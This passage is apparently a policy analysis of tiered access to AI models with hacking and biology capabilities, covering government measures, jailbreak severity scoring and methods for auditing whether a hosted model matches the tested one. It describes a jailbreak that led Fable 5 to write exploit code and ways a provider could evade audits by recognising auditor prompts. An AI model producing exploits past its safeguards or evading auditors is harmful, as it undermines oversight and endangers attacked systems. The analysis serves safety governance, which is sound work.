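| Public | General model with all safeguards | Fable, which hands flagged requests to an older model |
| Middle level for security | Daybreak Blue, with the outer safeguards off | No direct counterpart |
| Top level for security | Daybreak Red, with a model trained to refuse less | Mythos, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted |
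| Biology | GPT-Rosalind, a separate model | Mythos, with the biology safeguards lifted |
| Admission | Identity check, legal attestations and a hardware security key | Separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists |

The blocked tasks differ too. Tencent kept reverse engineering out of the security training of its model Hy4, while OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for malware analysis, which depends on reverse engineering. OpenAI reports how many offensive requests each level completes, Anthropic reports how many tasks an automated attacker finishes, and Moonshot reports a score on its own exploit test, so readers can't use these figures to rank the three companies' public models by how much hacking help they give.

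### Proposals for common levels

RUSI separates three groups that need access for different reasons: governments that assess a model, independent evaluators who test it, and defenders who use it to repair their own systems. It objects that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels that don't specify what the holder can do with the model. Its taskforce has developed a matrix that relates kinds of access to their risks. RUSI also wants to apply least privilege to the people who do the vetting. For example, a government's access to an unreleased model should cover only the capability under review and end on a set date.

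Other proposals sort the tools as well as the users. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed differential access for cyber defenders, which would promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous by default to everyone except vetted defenders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and RAND have worked on managed access to biological AI tools, with stricter checks on users of more dangerous tools. A regulator who adopted such tiers would still need a way to test whether tools in the lower tiers lack the restricted capabilities.

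### What governments have required

Government measures so far differ in what a developer has to supply.

| Measure | Status | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Notice and early access |
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Binding, lifted after 18 days | In practice, proof of better safeguards |
| Customer list for GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | At the administration's request | Customers for officials to approve |
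| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Proof of safeguards, to an auditor |
| China's draft export rules, October 2026 | Draft, with registration already in force | Notice now, possibly proof of absence later |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding law, voluntary code | Evaluations and proof of safeguards |

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the American review. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive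 order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that it also has no criteria for selecting partners.

A model that falls below the classified threshold has in effect passed a test for the absence of a capability, but outsiders can't know how weak it had to be to pass. The details agreed in August didn't change this. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, and that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Leaving them out would exempt the releases for which proof of absence matters most, because nobody can add safeguards to them afterwards.

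### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a binding power to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

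Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to at least eight other models. All of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

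The government reversed its decision in two steps. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In his letter, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier against the reported technique, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Nobody published the standard that Fable 5 had failed or the one it later met.

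Anthropic argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases, because no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the case supports it, because the bypass added little danger if weaker public models could do the same work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and reached the same view, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

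An official test of safeguards therefore needs some measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

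The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, while a universal jailbreak that worked on the first try and circulated online would score high on all four.

### Customer lists and auditors

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first go only to roughly 20 customers, whom it didn't name, approved by the administration. OpenAI believed Sol didn't cross the company's risk threshold, but acknowledged that unforeseen risks could arise if users combined the model with other tools. Approving customers controls who can use a capability, but it provides no evidence about the model itself. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step and opposed making it the long-term default. By August, Sol was available to the public.

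The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, deals with safeguards instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* lists the dates the companies later agreed on. The companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

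The auditors will start before the standards are due and have no deadline for finishing their work. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's classifier works as intended without judging whether it blocks the right tasks, and two companies could pass very different audits.

### China and the European Union

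China's draft rules of 16 October come closest to requiring proof of absence. Ding and Anderson report that the rules would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A developer who wants to publish weights abroad would then have good reason to show that the model can't carry out such attacks. But published accounts of the draft describe no test for this capability and no level of performance that would count as safe. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, considers removing offensive material from training a good compromise but says that no current method can eliminate the risk.

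The draft also requires licences for exporting the core technology of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) gives three thresholds, any one of which triggers the requirement: 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. None of these measures hacking ability specifically. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold. However, the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, before the consultation closed. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives developers a reason to publish quickly.

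For now, exporters of the listed technologies only have to give notice by registering beforehand. The final rules may be mild for open models, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government will offer streamlined and sometimes automatic licences for open-source technology. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) adds that the controls would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and APIs. The American directive, by contrast, cut foreigners off from a hosted service.

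The European Union has the most public legal basis for compliance checks. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints. The accompanying Code of Practice gives staged access, such as opening a model to vetted users first, as an example of a safeguard. It also calls on signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as effectively as realistic misusers could. This is a sensible condition for any claim that a capability is absent, but the Code sets no common pass mark. RUSI criticises the Code for promising evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.

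### Checking that the served version is the tested one

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, which includes the weights, the active modules, the classifiers, the provider's standing instructions to the model, and the fallback model. Providers change these often. Between June and November, Anthropic replaced Fable's cybersecurity classifier, narrowed its biology classifier, began sending biology requests to a different fallback model, and released two new versions.

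Anyone can check whether an open-weight model is the version that was tested by comparing the hash of its weights file with the hash of the tested file. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Users of a hosted model never receive the file, so they have to infer from the model's answers whether it has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical method for this:

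1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around ten answers to each, both from the reference model and from the service.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate the average similarity within the reference answers (*S*<sub>R</sub>), within the service's answers (*S*<sub>A</sub>) and between the two sets (*S*<sub>RA</sub>), and combine them as *D* = *S*<sub>R</sub> + *S*<sub>A</sub> − 2*S*<sub>RA</sub>.
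4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D*. If few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the service is probably running something different.

Suppose answers from the same source agree at six positions on average, and answers from different sources agree at four. Then *D* = 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about six and *D* would be close to zero.

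With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected about three in four changes, such as weight compression or a hidden watermark. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used programming examples and the test used Wikipedia text. This is encouraging for tiers, because if a provider trained a withheld skill back into a public model, tests on unrelated prompts might reveal the change.

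Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test doesn't reveal why a service differs, so these results don't show that any provider was dishonest.

### Later tests and their errors

Later work found that the method can miss altered models and flag unaltered ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models was below 20%, and usually close to 5%. At a significance level of 5%, that is little better than raising alarms at random. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model, because providers run them on different software.

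A dishonest provider could also use the wrong model for only some requests, or recognise an auditor's prompts and answer those with the right one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to counter this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution and legitimate differences in settings. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and scores how unlikely each answer from the service is under that model. Unusual settings raise or lower all the scores somewhat, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high, and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would explain.

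API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. When a provider swapped one answer in ten, API-TAIL caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two earlier tests never caught this in the comparison, which used short answers and thresholds that allowed for a wide range of honest settings. But API-TAIL almost never caught one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers, it was detected only 7% of the time.

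Frequent audits make false alarms more likely. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9% per audit, an honest provider that faced twelve independent monthly audits would have a 1 − 0.931<sup>12</sup> = 58% chance of at least one false alarm. A single alarm should therefore lead to a second test, not a penalty.

API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish. Gao and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers, so an outside tester could save a large sample on the day of the official test and use it as the reference later. But ordinary prompts may not reveal a change in restricted capabilities. Switching on a GRAM module hardly affects performance on general text, so a public service with its cybersecurity module on by mistake could look almost unchanged. The auditor therefore needs secret prompts close to the boundary of the tier, where classifiers may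 intervene and hide the underlying model. Legitimate fallback is another problem because it looks like partial substitution from the outside.

Matching outputs also can't establish that the parameters match, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed.

### Signed evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation lets a customer or regulator check what a provider is running without inferring it from the model's answers. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware. Before the model starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and, if the provider has set it up to do so, of the weights. It signs these hashes with a secret key built into the chip. The customer or regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the tested configuration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a further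 step, in which the chip certifies that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input.

The same hardware could link the test to the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment, so an auditor can verify the result without seeing the developer's weights. The provider would then have to serve a model with the same hash.

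Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a publicly verifiable policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions. It also mentions that Anthropic has published an approach to confidential inference. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a feature for its service, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers Nvidia's version through its API. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic has described a design but does not offer it to customers.

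Attestation also has weaknesses. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that it shifts trust to the chip maker and to whoever checks the signatures. Many systems also record only how the machine started up, which reveals nothing about the weights. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attackers may extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and protection on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips. The second limit matters most for the largest models, which need many chips.

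Cryptographic proofs could in theory remove the need to trust the hardware, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. Even a perfect attestation would show only that the provider is running the tested configuration, not that the test was adequate.

### A sample specification

The following example specification is for a public tier without exploit development, and all its figures are invented. It would support a claim about fine-tuning as well as one about refusals.

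| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excluded tasks | Writing or repairing working exploits, turning a patch or crash into an exploit, combining flaws to take control of a system |
| Allowed tasks | Reviewing code, explaining types of flaw, writing and testing patches, configuring systems securely |
| Configuration | Hashes of the weights, a list of active modules, and version numbers for classifiers, standing instructions and the fallback model |
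| Removal method | Filtering exploit material out of every training stage, and keeping any module that restores the skill off the public servers |
| Test before retraining | 300 unpublished tasks with ten attempts each, with tools on and with classifiers and fallback off |
| Recovery budget | Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of exploit material, then reinforcement learning on 200 practice targets |
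| Pass threshold | At most 8 of the 300 tasks solved, both before and after retraining |
| Usefulness | A score on ordinary programming within two points of the full model's |
| Outside tester | A public institute or accredited laboratory that writes the tasks, chooses the attacks and publishes the result |
| Full retest | After any change to the weights or active modules, after a credible report of recovery, and at least every six months |
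| Partial retest | After a change to the tools, instructions, classifiers or fallback model |

The tester counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts works. If a model solves 8 of 300 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for tasks of this kind is just under 5%. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, so a developer would need some margin to be confident of passing.

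The fine-tuning budget is about the same as that of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The reinforcement learning covers skills that a model can rebuild through practice. The usefulness requirement rules out models that pass by being bad at everything.

CAISI could plausibly do the testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would have to test whether removed capabilities can be recovered, as well as what the model can do initially, and publish enough of the results for customers to use them.

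Today's strongest programming models would probably fail, judging by how much hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro kept after Moonshot's removals. Fable would fail too, because it has the same weights as Mythos. Anthropic would need a separate specification for access restrictions, with the classifiers switched on and a jailbreak budget in place of the recovery budget. For instance, it could allow the attacker 400 turns per task, the same number Anthropic's automated attacker had, and limit how many tasks the attacker may complete. Customers would then know whether a tier's model lacks a capability or has it behind access restrictions.

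### Who gets to decide

A specification can define what a tier blocks, but somebody still has to decide who gets the full version. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied full access. A small security firm that an AI company turns away may now have nowhere to appeal. Axios adds that selective access lets AI companies make money from their most dangerous capabilities while restricting them, so they have a commercial stake in whom they admit.

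Published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to someone outside the company would address much of this. The June order also directs US agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but this doesn't help hospitals in other countries. The directive of 12 June showed that allies can lose access to a model overnight, and RUSI expects such episodes to lead other governments to build their own models or adopt Chinese open-weight ones. If RUSI is right, nationality is a poor basis for a tier, because it drives away honest users whom the provider could have monitored.

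According to Nolan, smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with government approval and that a handful of dominant firms are shaping the rules in private. A specification that is expensive to meet could make it harder for small developers to compete. A public institute could pay for the tests, and the rules could apply only to models above a published level of hacking ability, which would exempt most small developers. But neither step would help a small company that has a model above the threshold and can't afford to make a second version for the public.

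Critics of government control disagree about the remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the August framework a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the oversight so that the public can question it. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. RUSI argues that a government can more easily pressure companies that negotiate one at a time, and that a shared standard would give them firmer grounds for resisting.

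The best argument for secrecy is that developers could train on published test tasks, and attackers could learn from them. This justifies hiding the tasks, but not the threshold, the types of task or the reasons for a decision. Formal standards may take years, so RUSI suggests first agreeing on and publishing what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to demonstrate.
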